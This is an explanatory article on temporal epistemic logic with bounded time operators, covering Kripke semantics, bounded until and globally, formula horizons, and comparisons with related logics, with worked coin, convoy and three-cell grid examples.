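# Temporal epistemic logic with bounded time operators: reasoning about what agents know and when they know it

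## Why classical propositional logic cannot say who knows what, or when

Temporal epistemic logic is a family of formal languages for describing what agents know and how their knowledge changes over time. An agent is anything that receives information and can act on it, such as a person, a robot, a processor in a network, or a program that watches a machine for faults. The languages extend classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with two kinds of operator. Knowledge operators express that an agent, or every member of a group, knows something. Temporal operators express that something holds at later moments. In the bounded version of the logic, temporal operators include a number of time steps, so a formula can state that a condition holds throughout the next five steps or becomes true within ten.

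Engineers use temporal epistemic logic to write requirements for systems whose parts observe different things, and to check whether a design meets them. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026), a recent wireless networking paper, sets out to define what it means for a group of machines to recover from a disturbance without a central controller. One example is a convoy of vehicles that meets an unexpected change in the road. Recovery depends partly on knowledge, because the machines have to find out soon enough that their surroundings have changed. The paper goes beyond classical propositional logic because that logic evaluates statements as true or false, but doesn't account for the different information that agents have or how that information changes. Both claims about propositional logic need an argument, because it can do more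 than it seems to at first.

### Atoms, connectives and valuations

Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup. Agent 1 has looked under the cup, and agent 2 has not.

Propositional logic starts with atoms, basic sentences that are not broken into smaller parts. Let h be the atom "the coin shows heads" and w the atom "the coin weighs more than five grams". Connectives build larger sentences, or formulas, from atoms: ¬h (not h), h ∧ w (h and w), h ∨ w (h or w, or both), and h → w (if h then w, which is false only when h is true and w is false). A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to each atom, which determines whether each formula is true. Two atoms have four possible valuations. In the example, the coin shows heads and weighs more than five grams, so the valuation that describes it makes both h and w true.

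The classical connectives are truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of a compound depends only on the truth values of its parts. A one-place connective such as "not" has two possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are four one-place truth functions. For n places there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which gives sixteen for two places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) gives the proof that ¬, ∧ and ∨ can express all of these functions, for any number of places. Adding another truth-functional connective therefore cannot make propositional logic more expressive.

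### No truth-functional connective can mean "agent 1 knows"

Agent 1 looked at the coin but did not weigh it, so agent 1 knows h but not w, although both are true. If a connective k meant "agent 1 knows that", k(h) would be true and k(w) false. But the output of a truth-functional connective depends only on the truth value of its input, and h and w have the same truth value, so no truth-functional connective can mean "agent 1 knows that".

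Going through the four candidates one at a time makes the result more concrete.

| Output when the input is true | Output when the input is false | What agent 1 would then know |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | everything, falsehoods included |
| true | false | every truth |
| false | true | every falsehood and no truth |
| false | false | nothing |

Knowledge is usually understood to exclude falsehoods, which rules out the first and third rows. Under the remaining two, an agent is either omniscient or completely ignorant, and agent 1 is neither.

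The argument is standard in logic teaching and is not specific to coins or knowledge. Occidental College's *Truth-functional vs. Non-truth-functional Operators* applies it to belief, using the example of a man who believes that grass is green but may never have heard which ski resort a magazine ranked first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* applies it to "necessarily". It is true that 2 + 2 = 4 and that someone is reading an encyclopedia article, but only the first is necessarily true.

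If looking under the cup is the only way to find out about the coin, one can add an atom l, "agent 1 has looked under the cup", and let h ∧ l stand for "agent 1 knows h". *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) contains an example where this approach fails. Bob is going to be late for an interview with Alice. He leaves a message asking a mutual friend, Carol, to warn Alice, and he cannot tell whether Carol has done so. Two of the situations in the example agree on every atom, with Alice on time and Bob late, but Alice knows that Bob will be late in only one of them. Because a valuation determines the value of every propositional formula, every formula over those atoms has the same value in both situations, so none can mean "Alice knows that Bob will be late".

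The remedy, due to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, is to consider a set of situations instead of a single one. A world is one way the situation could be at a moment, and it fixes the truth of every atom. The coin example has four worlds: heads and heavy, heads and light, tails and heavy, and tails and light. Agent 1 has looked at the coin and ruled out the two tails worlds, while agent 2 cannot rule out any. An agent knows a sentence when it is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out. The accessibility relation records these worlds for each agent. Agent 1 knows h because it is true in both heads worlds, but does not know w because it is false in one of them. Agent 2 knows neither, but does know h ∨ ¬h, which is true in all four worlds.

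In that last case, it is true that agent 2 knows that the coin either shows heads or does not, but false that agent 2 either knows that it shows heads or knows that it does not. Propositional logic has a single law of excluded middle, h ∨ ¬h. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, adding a knowledge operator splits this law into several similar-looking formulas, only some of which are always true.

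### One valuation describes one moment

Now suppose time passes in discrete steps 0, 1, 2, ..., and agent 2 lifts the cup at step 4. Up to step 3, agent 2 does not know that the coin shows heads, but from step 4 on, it does.

A single valuation cannot represent an agent's change from ignorance to knowledge. Suppose the atom k stands for "agent 2 knows that the coin shows heads", leaving aside how its truth value is determined. Describing the change requires ¬k for the earlier steps and k for the later ones. Since propositional logic has no way to refer to different moments, the description becomes ¬k ∧ k, which is false under every valuation.

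The natural thing to try next is a sequence of valuations. A run is one complete history of a system, giving the actual world at each step. In the coin's run, the coin is heads and heavy at every step, so nothing marks step 4. At that step, the set of worlds that agent 2 could not rule out shrank from four to two, but that set is not a fact about the coin. In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2018) define a run so that each step records both the state of the environment and a "local state" for each agent, meaning whatever information the agent has at that point. The lifting of the cup then appears as a change in agent 2's local state. Alshammari and Bennis keep the run as a bare sequence of worlds and store the agents' information separately, step by step. Both approaches need a description of what each agent can tell as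 well as a description of the facts.

### Can extra atoms do the job?

A defender of propositional logic can answer these objections by adding one atom for "agent 2 knows h at step 3" and another for "agent 2 knows h at step 4". The first is false and the second is true, so there is no contradiction. Anything that an agent might know at any time can have its own atom.

Classical propositional logic needs a separate atom for each statement about what an agent knows at each step. Suppose there is one fact h about a coin, two agents and ten steps, and knowledge can be nested up to three levels deep, as in "1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows h". Each step then needs 15 atoms: one for h itself, two for statements with one "knows", four for those with two and eight for those with three. Ten steps need 150 atoms, and a third agent raises the total to 400.

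Three levels of nested knowledge is a modest limit. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse a game in which two players alternate over at most three moves, and the first player's opening choice depends on knowing that the second knows that the first is rational. Longer games of the same type need deeper nesting.

The 150 atoms still do not cover everything. They do not include "1 knows that 2 does not know h", and negating an existing atom does not produce it. Negating "1 knows that 2 knows h" gives the weaker claim "1 does not know that 2 knows h", which is also true when agent 1 has no idea what agent 2 has seen. Compound facts need atoms too, since an agent can know h ∨ w without knowing h and without knowing w. Two basic facts give sixteen compounds that differ in meaning, and three give 256.

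Some of the 150 atoms are redundant on the standard idealised account, in which an agent who knows something also knows that they know it. "1 knows that 1 knows h" is then equivalent to "1 knows h". If every such repetition collapses, only seven of the fifteen statements remain distinct, and 70 atoms are enough. But propositional logic doesn't justify this reduction, because its atoms have no inner structure and may take any combination of truth values. The atoms for "1 knows that 1 knows h at step 4" and "1 knows h at step 4" are therefore as independent as any other two.

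This lack of connection is a worse problem than the number of atoms. The 150 atoms have 2¹⁵⁰ valuations, about 10⁴⁵, and nearly all of them are absurd. For instance, a valuation can make "2 knows h at step 4" true and h at step 4 false. Excluding this kind of absurdity takes 140 extra premises, because "if an agent knows it, then it is so" must be written separately for each of the fourteen statements that contain "knows", at each of ten steps. The redundancies require another 80 if the full set of atoms stays in use. In a logic with a knowledge operator K_i, read "agent i knows that", the formula K_i φ → φ, where φ is any formula, replaces all 140 premises and also covers any agent or step added later.

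The defender is still right that a patient person or a computer can write out a statement like "agent 2 knows by step 4" in propositional logic, given a fixed finite system and a limit on the steps and the depth of nesting. Computers regularly do something similar. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes methods that check a system by translating the question into one about Boolean formulas, which are formulas of propositional logic. It also mentions earlier work that replaced knowledge with purpose-made propositions, so that tools without a knowledge operator could do the checking.

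But these methods translate a requirement that the engineer has already stated in a language that can express knowledge and time. A program expands the requirement into a propositional formula for one particular system. For a different system the expansion changes, but the requirement stays the same. Propositional logic lacks a uniform language like this, in which "agent 2 knows within five steps" is the same sentence for any coin, any number of agents and any length of history, and in which general laws connect that sentence to others. If a history has no last step, a formula with an atom for every step would be infinitely long, and propositional formulas must be finite.

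### Why the language needs both kinds of operator

Knowledge operators cannot express deadlines without temporal operators. Suppose two tables are exactly alike at step 0, with the same coin, the same cup, and the same worlds that each agent cannot rule out. Agent 2 will lift the cup at step 4 at the first table and at step 40 at the second. "Within five steps, agent 2 will know how the coin landed" is therefore true at the first table and false at the second. A formula made only of atoms, connectives and knowledge operators concerns the present step, so at step 0 it has the same value at both tables and cannot express this statement.

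Temporal operators without knowledge operators have the opposite limitation, since they can express when facts hold but not who knows them. If the cup is replaced with a glass one, the coin's history stays the same, and so does the truth of every sentence about what the coin shows now, next, always or within five steps. A language that refers only to facts and their timing therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though agent 2 now knows from the start what it previously learned only at step 4.

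The glass cup example has a parallel in machine monitoring. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) study an observer who receives some of a system's signals but cannot see a fault directly. In one of their examples, a history with a fault gives the observer the same readings forever as a history without one, so the observer never finds out. If the observer could also see the fault signal, the possible histories would not change, and neither would the truth value of any purely temporal sentence about them, but the observer would know of each fault the moment it happened. "A fault occurs" and "the observer knows within D steps that a fault has occurred" are therefore different requirements, and someone who has to shut the machine down needs the second.

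The number D also matters. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a system in which every fault eventually produces a telltale signal, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. The observer always learns of the fault eventually, but for every D there is a history in which, D steps after the fault, the observer still does not know of it. The system would nevertheless satisfy a requirement stated with an operator that means only "eventually".

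Some requirements combine knowledge with ignorance. Raimondi's *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* describes a well-known puzzle in which three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning which one. Each tosses a coin that only the tosser and one neighbour can see. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that anyone who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" answers means that one of the three paid. A cryptographer who did not pay must then know that one of the others did, but not which one. Temporal operators can describe the tosses and announcements, but what a listener can work out from them is a matter of knowledge. Raimondi gives this as an example of a requirement that temporal operators alone may struggle to express.

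### The two traditions and how they met

Operators for knowledge and operators for time have separate origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the formal study of knowledge to G. H. von Wright's 1951 work, which Hintikka extended in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the book that interpreted knowledge through possible worlds. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced operators for "it will be the case" and "it was the case" in the 1950s, with questions about free will and predestination in mind. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about whether programs are correct, and it has since become an ordinary tool of software engineering. Halpern and colleagues credit Sato, also in 1977, with the first formal propositional logic of both knowledge and time.

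Logics of knowledge and logics of time were combined mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, when computer scientists wanted to analyse networks of processors that each have only partial information about what is going on. Parikh and Ramanujam, Halpern and Moses, and Rosenschein independently developed models in which runs record a local state for every agent. By the end of the 1980s there were many competing logics of knowledge and time. Halpern and colleagues complain that these often shared a notation but made different assumptions about the agents, such as whether they always know the time or ever forget anything. Halpern and Vardi published a classification in 1989 that distinguished 96 logics, based on sixteen combinations of assumptions and six choices of language. Two textbooks followed in 1995, one by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi and the other by Meyer and van der Hoek.

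Alshammari and Bennis draw on this tradition to list what their language must express. It must represent what each agent knows, does not know and considers possible, what all the agents know, and how knowledge changes as agents sense, communicate and suffer disturbances. It must also express that agents are following the best available course of action, individually and as a group. Knowledge and temporal operators can express everything except this last requirement. For that, Alshammari and Bennis resort to the defender's own device and introduce, for each agent, a plain atom meaning that the agent is currently acting optimally.

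## The grammar and the bounded time operators

The whole language of Alshammari and Bennis fits on one line:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | G_[0,β) φ | φ U_[0,α] φ | K_i φ

This line is a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas. The sign ::= means "can take the form", and the vertical bars separate the permitted forms. Because φ stands for any formula, formulas built with these rules can be used to build larger ones.

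### Reading the grammar

The formula ⊤ is always true, and ⊥, short for ¬⊤, is always false. The letter p stands for any atom. The grammar includes only the connectives "not" and "or" because they are enough to define the rest. For example, φ ∧ ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. The formula K_i φ means that agent i knows φ at the present step.

The grammar also has two time operators. The formula G_[0,β) φ (bounded globally) means that φ holds now and keeps holding until β steps have passed. The formula φ U_[0,α] ψ (bounded until) means that ψ comes true within α steps and that φ holds at every step before it does.

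As usual for intervals, a square bracket includes the endpoint and a round one excludes it. G_[0,3) therefore covers three steps, the present one and the two after it, so β is a duration. Under U_[0,6], ψ can come true at any of the seven steps at distances 0 to 6, so α is a deadline. It is easy to make an off-by-one error because U_[0,6] includes the step at distance 6 and G_[0,6) does not.

Both numbers must be at least 1. This restriction doesn't reduce what the logic can express, because G_[0,1) φ already means the same as φ, and φ U ψ with a deadline of 0 would mean the same as ψ.

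### Building and evaluating a formula

Suppose two vehicles in a convoy have lost their radio link, and let q be the atom "the link is up". An engineer wants the link to come back within six steps and then stay up for at least three. The formula grows from the inside out:

1. q is an atom, so it is a formula.
2. ¬q is a formula, because q is.
3. G_[0,3) q is a formula, and means that the link is up now and for the next two steps.
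4. (¬q) U_[0,6] G_[0,3) q is a formula, because ¬q and G_[0,3) q both are.

Without the brackets around ¬q, a reader could take the formula to be ¬(q U_[0,6] G_[0,3) q), which denies an until formula instead of asserting one. Alshammari and Bennis write their requirement for a group's recovery in the same form as the bracketed original, with a statement about what everyone knows in place of q.

A formula is true or false relative to a run and a step. For a given run and step t, the truth clauses are:

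- G_[0,β) φ is true at t if φ is true at every step t′ with t ≤ t′ < t + β.
- φ U_[0,α] ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some step t″ with t ≤ t″ ≤ t + α, and φ is true at every step t′ with t ≤ t′ < t″.

The clause for until differs a little from the everyday English word. If ψ is already true at t, the formula is true whatever the value of φ, because there are no earlier steps to check. The clause also allows φ to stay true after ψ becomes true. But ψ must be true at some step by the deadline, however long φ stays true.

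Here is the engineer's formula on a run in which the link comes back for a single step, drops, and then returns for four.

| Step | q | G_[0,3) q | (¬q) U_[0,6] G_[0,3) q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |
| 5 | true | true | true |
| 6 | true | true | true |
| 7 | true | false | false |
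| 8 | true | false | false |
| 9 | false | false | depends on later steps |

Each column depends only on the columns to its left. G_[0,3) q is true at step 5 because q is true at steps 5, 6 and 7. G_[0,3) q is false at step 7, even though the link is up then, because the link fails again at step 9.

At step 3 the whole formula is true because G_[0,3) q becomes true at step 5, two steps later, and the link is down at steps 3 and 4. At step 0 the formula is false, even though step 5 is within the deadline, because ¬q would have to hold at every step from 0 to 4 and the link is up at step 2. An engineer who doesn't mind the link coming up briefly before it stays up can replace ¬q with ⊤ to get ⊤ U_[0,6] G_[0,3) q, which is true at step 0.

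### Eventually, globally and next

Replacing ¬q with ⊤ works for any formula. The formula ⊤ U_[0,α] φ expresses "bounded eventually", meaning that φ holds at some point within α steps, because ⊤ places no condition on the steps before φ comes true.

Bounded globally then turns out to be dispensable. To say that φ holds throughout a stretch of steps is to deny that ¬φ holds anywhere in it, so for β ≥ 2

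G_[0,β) φ ≡ ¬(⊤ U_[0,β−1] ¬φ)

where ≡ means that the two sides have the same truth value at every step of every run. The bound drops by one because the interval for G leaves out its right endpoint and the interval for U includes it. When β is 1 the right-hand side would need a deadline of 0, which the grammar forbids, but G_[0,1) φ is just φ.

The grammar has no operator for "at the next step" either. Many temporal logics take this operator, X, as basic. Here one can define it:

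Xφ ≡ G_[0,2) φ ∨ (¬φ ∧ ⊤ U_[0,1] φ)

If φ is true now, the part in brackets is false, and G_[0,2) φ is true exactly when φ is also true at the next step. If φ is false now, G_[0,2) φ is false, and ⊤ U_[0,1] φ is true exactly when φ is true at the next step. In both cases, the right-hand side has the same value as φ at the next step.

The definition is indirect because Alshammari and Bennis's until includes the present step. *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (2011), a study of languages for regions that change over time, defines "next ψ" directly as ⊥ U ψ. This works for a strict until, where φ U ψ requires ψ to be true at some later step and φ to hold at every step strictly between the present and that one. Since ⊥ never holds, ⊥ U ψ requires a later step where ψ is true with no steps in between, which must be the next step. Under the truth clause above, ⊥ U_[0,α] ψ is equivalent to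 ψ, because the present step is the only one where ψ can be true without requiring ⊥ to hold at an earlier step.

With X, a window can also start later than the present. "The link will be up at some point between three and five steps from now" is written XXX(⊤ U_[0,2] q).

### The bounds save space but add no expressive power

With X available, until unrolls one step at a time. Either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the rest of the requirement holds from the next step, with a deadline one step closer:

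φ U_[0,α] ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U_[0,α−1] ψ)) for α ≥ 2

φ U_[0,1] ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Xψ)

A deadline of 3, for instance, gives

φ U_[0,3] ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Xψ)))))

Bounded globally unrolls in the same way, with G_[0,β) φ ≡ φ ∧ X G_[0,β−1) φ for β ≥ 2. Unrolling the time operators of any formula, innermost first, therefore leaves X as its only time operator. Since X is itself definable from the bounded operators, the two versions of the language can express the same things.

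The bounds make formulas shorter. An until with deadline α unrolls into α + 1 copies of ψ and α copies of φ, and nesting multiplies the copies. The engineer's formula contains q twice. Its unrolled form contains q 27 times, because it has seven copies of G_[0,3) q, each with three occurrences of q, and six copies of ¬q.

When the deadline is large, a bounded until is much shorter than its unrolled form, because the length of a written number grows much more slowly than the number. The deadline 1,048,575 takes twenty binary digits to write, but unrolling an until with that deadline produces 1,048,576 copies of ψ. Each additional digit roughly doubles the count. A cleverer rewriting could avoid some of the copying, but the formula would still be long, because each X moves the point of evaluation by only one step. A formula whose truth depends on what happens 1,048,575 steps from now therefore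 needs at least that many occurrences of X.

In *The BMC Method for the Existential Part of RTCTLK*, Woźna-Szcześniak, Zbrzezny and Zbrzezny (2011) justify bounded time operators by comparing them with nested next operators, which can also express "within 30 time units" but produce formulas that are "very complex and cumbersome to work with". Bollig and colleagues make the same comparison for the requirement that an observer detect a fault within D steps, where the delay can be written as D nested next operators or as a single bound in binary.

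Defining X instead of including it in the grammar makes formulas with nested uses of X grow exponentially when the definition is expanded. The definition contains φ three times, so two nested uses of X produce nine copies of φ, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. The abbreviation is harmless on paper, but a program that handles such formulas would do better to treat X as a basic operator.

### The horizon

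At step 9 in the table, the value of the engineer's formula depends on steps that the table doesn't show. How many more would settle it? The horizon of a formula is the number of steps ahead that can affect its truth, and it follows from the way the formula is built. Writing h(φ) for the horizon of φ:

- h(⊤) = h(p) = 0
- h(¬φ) = h(φ)
- h(φ ∨ ψ) is the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ)
- h(G_[0,β) φ) = β − 1 + h(φ)
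- h(φ U_[0,α] ψ) is the larger of α − 1 + h(φ) and α + h(ψ)
- h(K_i φ) = h(φ)

The until clause has two parts because ψ may come true as late as α steps from now, while φ has to hold at most up to the step before that. A knowledge operator adds no steps because it concerns other worlds at the same step.

In (¬q) U_[0,6] G_[0,3) q, the horizon of ¬q is 0 and that of G_[0,3) q is 2, so the horizon of the whole formula is max(5 + 0, 6 + 2) = 8. Some runs do have to be observed up to step 8. If the link is down from step 0 to step 5 and up at steps 6 and 7, the formula is true at step 0 exactly when the link is also up at step 8.

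The horizon is a worst case, and a formula's value is often settled sooner. In the table, the value at step 0 is settled by step 3, when the link drops after its single step. The recursion can also overestimate the horizon, as with G_[0,5) ⊤, which gets a horizon of 4 although it is always true.

Every formula is finite and every bound in it is a number, so every formula has a finite horizon. Alshammari and Bennis can therefore check their requirements on a finite stretch of a run. For the same reason, the language cannot express "eventually" or "always" without a time limit. Suppose a formula with horizon h meant "the link will eventually be up", with no deadline. Compare a run in which the link is never up with one in which it is up only at step h + 1, and let the agents' accessibility relations be the same in both. The two runs agree up to step h, so the formula has the same value at step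 0 of each. But the link eventually comes up in only one of them, so the formula cannot have that meaning. "Always" cannot be expressed either, because "always φ" is the denial of "eventually ¬φ".

There are partial ways around this. Requiring a formula to hold at every step of every run has the same effect as placing "always" in front of it. That doesn't help with a requirement such as "at some point the link comes up and stays up for good", where "always" belongs inside the formula. For a system with n states, one can also replace "q always holds on every run" with G_[0,n) q, evaluated at the start of every run, because any state the system can reach is reachable in fewer than n steps. But the formula then depends on the number of states in the system.

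*Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic* (Kosaian, Wang and Sloan, 2025) also puts finite bounds on the temporal operators, in a logic without knowledge operators. The paper formalises this logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs.

### Other ways to combine knowledge with bounded time

Several earlier languages combine knowledge operators with time bounds, but they model time differently. RTCTLK adds knowledge to a logic of branching time. *Bounded Model Checking for the Existential Part of Real-Time CTL and Knowledge* (Woźna-Szcześniak, 2009) gives a method for checking its formulas. TECTLK, from *Bounded Model Checking for Knowledge and Real Time* (Lomuscio, Penczek and Woźna, 2007), measures time in real numbers. EMTLK, from *Checking EMTLK Properties of Timed Interpreted Systems via Bounded Model Checking* (Woźna-Szcześniak, 2014), uses single runs and measures time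 in whole numbers. KMTL comes from Bollig and colleagues. The table gives the basic time operators of each language, except that for RTCTLK it gives only those of the existential part.

| Language | Time | Basic time operators | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshammari and Bennis | single run, discrete | globally, until | from 0 to a finite bound |
| RTCTLK | branching, discrete | next, until, globally | any start, finite or unlimited end |
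| TECTLK | branching, dense | until, release | any start, finite or unlimited end, endpoints included or not |
| EMTLK | single run, discrete | until, release | any start, finite or unlimited end |
| KMTL | single run, discrete | next, yesterday, first-time until and since | any start, finite or unlimited end |

In a branching-time language, a formula is true or false at a state, the system may continue from that state in several ways, and each time operator includes a claim about those continuations. The RTCTLK formula E(φ U_I ψ) means that on some continuation ψ comes true at a distance within the window I, and φ holds until then. Suppose a train may brake or roll on. "Some continuation brings the train to a halt in fewer than 30 steps" is then a single formula, true at the present state. In the language of Alshammari and Bennis, "the train halts within 29 steps" is true on one run and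 false on another, and no time operator ranges over the alternative runs.

The published grammars for RTCTLK, TECTLK and EMTLK cover only the existential part of each logic, which asserts that some run or some indistinguishable state exists. Negation applies only to atoms, and possibility operators replace knowledge operators. This suits the checking method, which searches for an example. To test whether every run meets a deadline, an engineer searches for one that misses it. A language that allows ¬ in front of any formula can define "release", the counterpart of until under negation, from until. These grammars restrict negation, so the table lists release as a separate operator. φ R_I ψ requires ψ to hold throughout the window I, except at moments after φ has been true.

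Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate TECTLK, which uses dense time, with a railway crossing, where a train enters the crossing between 300 and 500 time units after it approaches. In one run, 100 units pass between the approach and the controller's signal to lower the gate, and then another 30.5 units pass. With whole-number steps, G_[0,3) and G_[0,2] would be the same operator, since both cover distances 0, 1 and 2. In dense time, G_[0,3) also covers 2.5 and 2.99, so the grammar has to list open and closed intervals separately. There is no next operator, because between any two moments lies another. Until therefore cannot be unrolled one step at a time, and the argument that bounds only make formulas shorter no longer applies.

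The unrolling argument above depends on each step lasting exactly one unit of time, so it can fail even when time comes in whole numbers. In *SAT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Timed Interpreted Systems and the RTECTLK Properties*, Woźna-Szcześniak and Szcześniak (2015) apply the existential part of RTCTLK to systems with clocks. A single transition in these systems may take any whole number of time units, so "after the next transition" does not specify a fixed amount of time. Woźna-Szcześniak and Szcześniak drop the next operator from the grammar and point out that nesting it could not express the bounded properties.

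Windows that start later than 0 make some formulas much shorter. In EMTLK the window [1,2) contains only the distance 1, so ⊤ U_[1,2) φ means "φ holds one time unit from now" and uses a single copy of φ. The formula ⊤ U_[20,21) φ means that φ holds exactly twenty units from now, which takes 3.5 billion copies of φ when written with the defined X. EMTLK also allows the window [0,∞), so it can express "eventually" with no deadline.

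### Past operators and first-time until

KMTL is the only one of the five with past operators. Yφ, "yesterday", means that φ held one step ago, so it is false at the first step of a run. "φ since ψ", the past counterpart of until, means that ψ held at some earlier or present step and φ has held at every step after that. Bollig and colleagues regard past operators as essential for their purpose, because an observer who works out that a fault has occurred usually does so after the event.

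KMTL uses a first-time until operator, written U¹. An ordinary until with window [3,5] is satisfied if ψ is true at some step between three and five steps from now and φ holds at every step before it. First-time until also requires this to be the first step, counting from the present, at which ψ is true. Bollig and colleagues state that φ U¹_I ψ is equivalent to (φ ∧ ¬ψ) U_I ψ.

Suppose an alarm sounds only at steps 1 and 4 of a run, and let the atom a mean "the alarm is sounding".

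| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | false | true | false | false | true | false |
| ⊤ U_[3,5] a | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| ⊤ U¹_[3,5] a | false | false | false | false | false | false |

At step 0, ordinary until is true because the alarm at step 4 is four steps away, inside the window. First-time until is false because the first alarm is one step away, outside the window. The two operators disagree again at step 1, where the alarm is already sounding and so is at distance 0.

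When the window starts at 0, the two readings agree. If ψ is true at some step before the deadline and φ holds until then, the first step at which ψ is true is also before the deadline, and φ holds until that step. Every until in the language of Alshammari and Bennis has a window that starts at 0, so their formulas mean the same thing under either reading.

For later windows, the choice affects how long a formula has to be. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *Metric Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Strict First-Time Semantics*, introduced the first-time reading for a logic without knowledge operators. They found that this logic can express only what ordinary temporal logic without bounds can, but that the latter needs exponentially longer formulas for some properties. First-time until does lose one shortcut that ordinary until provides. With ordinary until, ⊤ U_[k,k] ψ means that ψ is true exactly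 k steps from now, whatever happens in between. With first-time until, it also means that ψ is false at every step from now until then. To place ψ k steps ahead without that extra condition, one can write X k times before ψ.

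## What it means for an agent to know something or consider it possible

We can evaluate the time operators on a run alone, but to evaluate the knowledge operator K_i, we also need to know which worlds agent i cannot rule out. A Kripke structure records these worlds for every agent.

### Kripke structures

In the version that Alshammari and Bennis use, the structure for a given step has three parts:

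- a nonempty set W of worlds
- for each agent i, an accessibility relation R_i, which is a set of pairs of worlds
- a valuation v, which lists the atoms that are true in each world

A pair (w, w′) in R_i is a link from w to w′, meaning that agent i cannot rule out w′ if w is the actual world. We then say that w′ is accessible from w. The set W and the valuation stay the same from step to step, but the relations can change as agents gain information. The run determines which world is actual.

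For a formula φ without time operators, K_i φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world accessible from w for agent i. The truth of a formula about later steps also depends on how the run continues.

R_i has links from every world, not just the actual one, because a formula can describe what one agent knows about another's knowledge. To evaluate K_1 K_2 φ, "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ", we go to each world that agent 1 cannot rule out and check which worlds agent 2 could not rule out there. A list of the worlds that each agent cannot rule out from the actual world would be enough for formulas such as K_1 φ, but not for K_1 K_2 φ.

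The links between worlds usually come from a description of what each agent can observe. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) uses the standard rule, which links two worlds for agent i when i's local state is the same in both.

### "Does not know" and "knows that not"

The formula K_i ¬φ means that φ is false at every accessible world. Its negation, ¬K_i ¬φ, therefore means that φ is true at at least one accessible world. We write P_i φ for this negation and read it as "agent i considers φ possible".

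There are four cases, depending on what the accessible worlds are like.

| Worlds accessible to agent i | K_i φ | K_i ¬φ | P_i φ | P_i ¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one, and φ is true at all of them | true | false | true | false |
| φ is true at some and false at others | false | false | true | true |
| at least one, and φ is false at all of them | false | true | false | true |
| none | true | true | false | false |

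"Agent i does not know φ" is written ¬K_i φ, and "agent i knows that φ is false" is written K_i ¬φ. The first is true and the second false when φ is true at some of the agent's accessible worlds and false at others. The agent then does not know whether φ is true. In an example from Lomuscio and Penczek, two trains share a tunnel with room for only one. A train in the tunnel knows that the other train is not there, but a train outside does not know whether the other is inside. If train 1 is outside, this is written ¬K_1 φ ∧ ¬K_1 ¬φ, where φ is "train 2 is in the tunnel".

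In the bottom row of the table, no world is accessible, so there is no accessible world where φ is false, and K_i φ is true by definition. K_i ¬φ and K_i ⊥ are true for the same reason. The agent "knows" everything, including contradictions, and considers nothing possible. The formula K_i φ → P_i φ, which seems obvious in English, therefore fails in this case. It holds when at least one world is accessible, because if K_i φ is true, then φ is true at that world, which makes P_i φ true.

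### The three-cell grid

The main example of Alshammari and Bennis is a strip of three cells, each either white or black. Agent 1 is on cell 1 and agent 2 is on cell 3, and each sees only the colour of its own cell. The atom H_1 means "cell 1 is white" and B_1 means "cell 1 is black", with similar atoms for the other two cells. Six atoms have 64 valuations, but each cell has exactly one colour, which leaves eight worlds:

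HHH, HHB, HBH, HBB, BHH, BHB, BBH, BBB

The letters give the colours of cells 1, 2 and 3 in order. (The paper gives the number of worlds as four but then lists all eight, and one of its captions puts agent 2 on cell 2.) In the actual world, HBH, only the middle cell is black, and neither agent can see it.

At step 0, agent 1 has a link between any two worlds that agree on cell 1, and agent 2 has a link between any two that agree on cell 3. From HBH, the accessible worlds are:

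- for agent 1: HHH, HHB, HBH and HBB
- for agent 2: HHH, HBH, BHH and BBH

Cell 1 is white in all four of agent 1's worlds, so K_1 H_1 is true. Cell 3 is white in two of them and black in the other two, so agent 1 considers both colours possible.

Agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows the colour of cell 3, even though agent 1 does not know the colour itself. This is because agent 2 would see a white cell and know H_3 in HHH and HBH, and would see a black cell and know B_3 in HHB and HBB.

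The agents then exchange formulas as messages. Agent 1 sends K_1 H_1 and agent 2 sends K_2 H_3. Agent 1 works out that K_2 H_3 is true in the four worlds where cell 3 is white, and deletes its links to the other four. Agent 2 likewise deletes its links to the worlds where cell 1 is black. Alshammari and Bennis call this kind of update REFINE. REFINE only removes links, so the new relation is always a subset of the old one.

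From HBH, both agents can now access only HHH and HBH. Here is how some formulas change at the actual world.

| Formula | Before the messages | After the messages |
|---|---|---|
| K_1 H_1 | true | true |
| K_1 H_3 | false | true |
| P_1 B_3 | true | false |
| K_2 H_1 | false | true |
| P_2 B_1 | true | false |
| K_1 B_2 | false | false |
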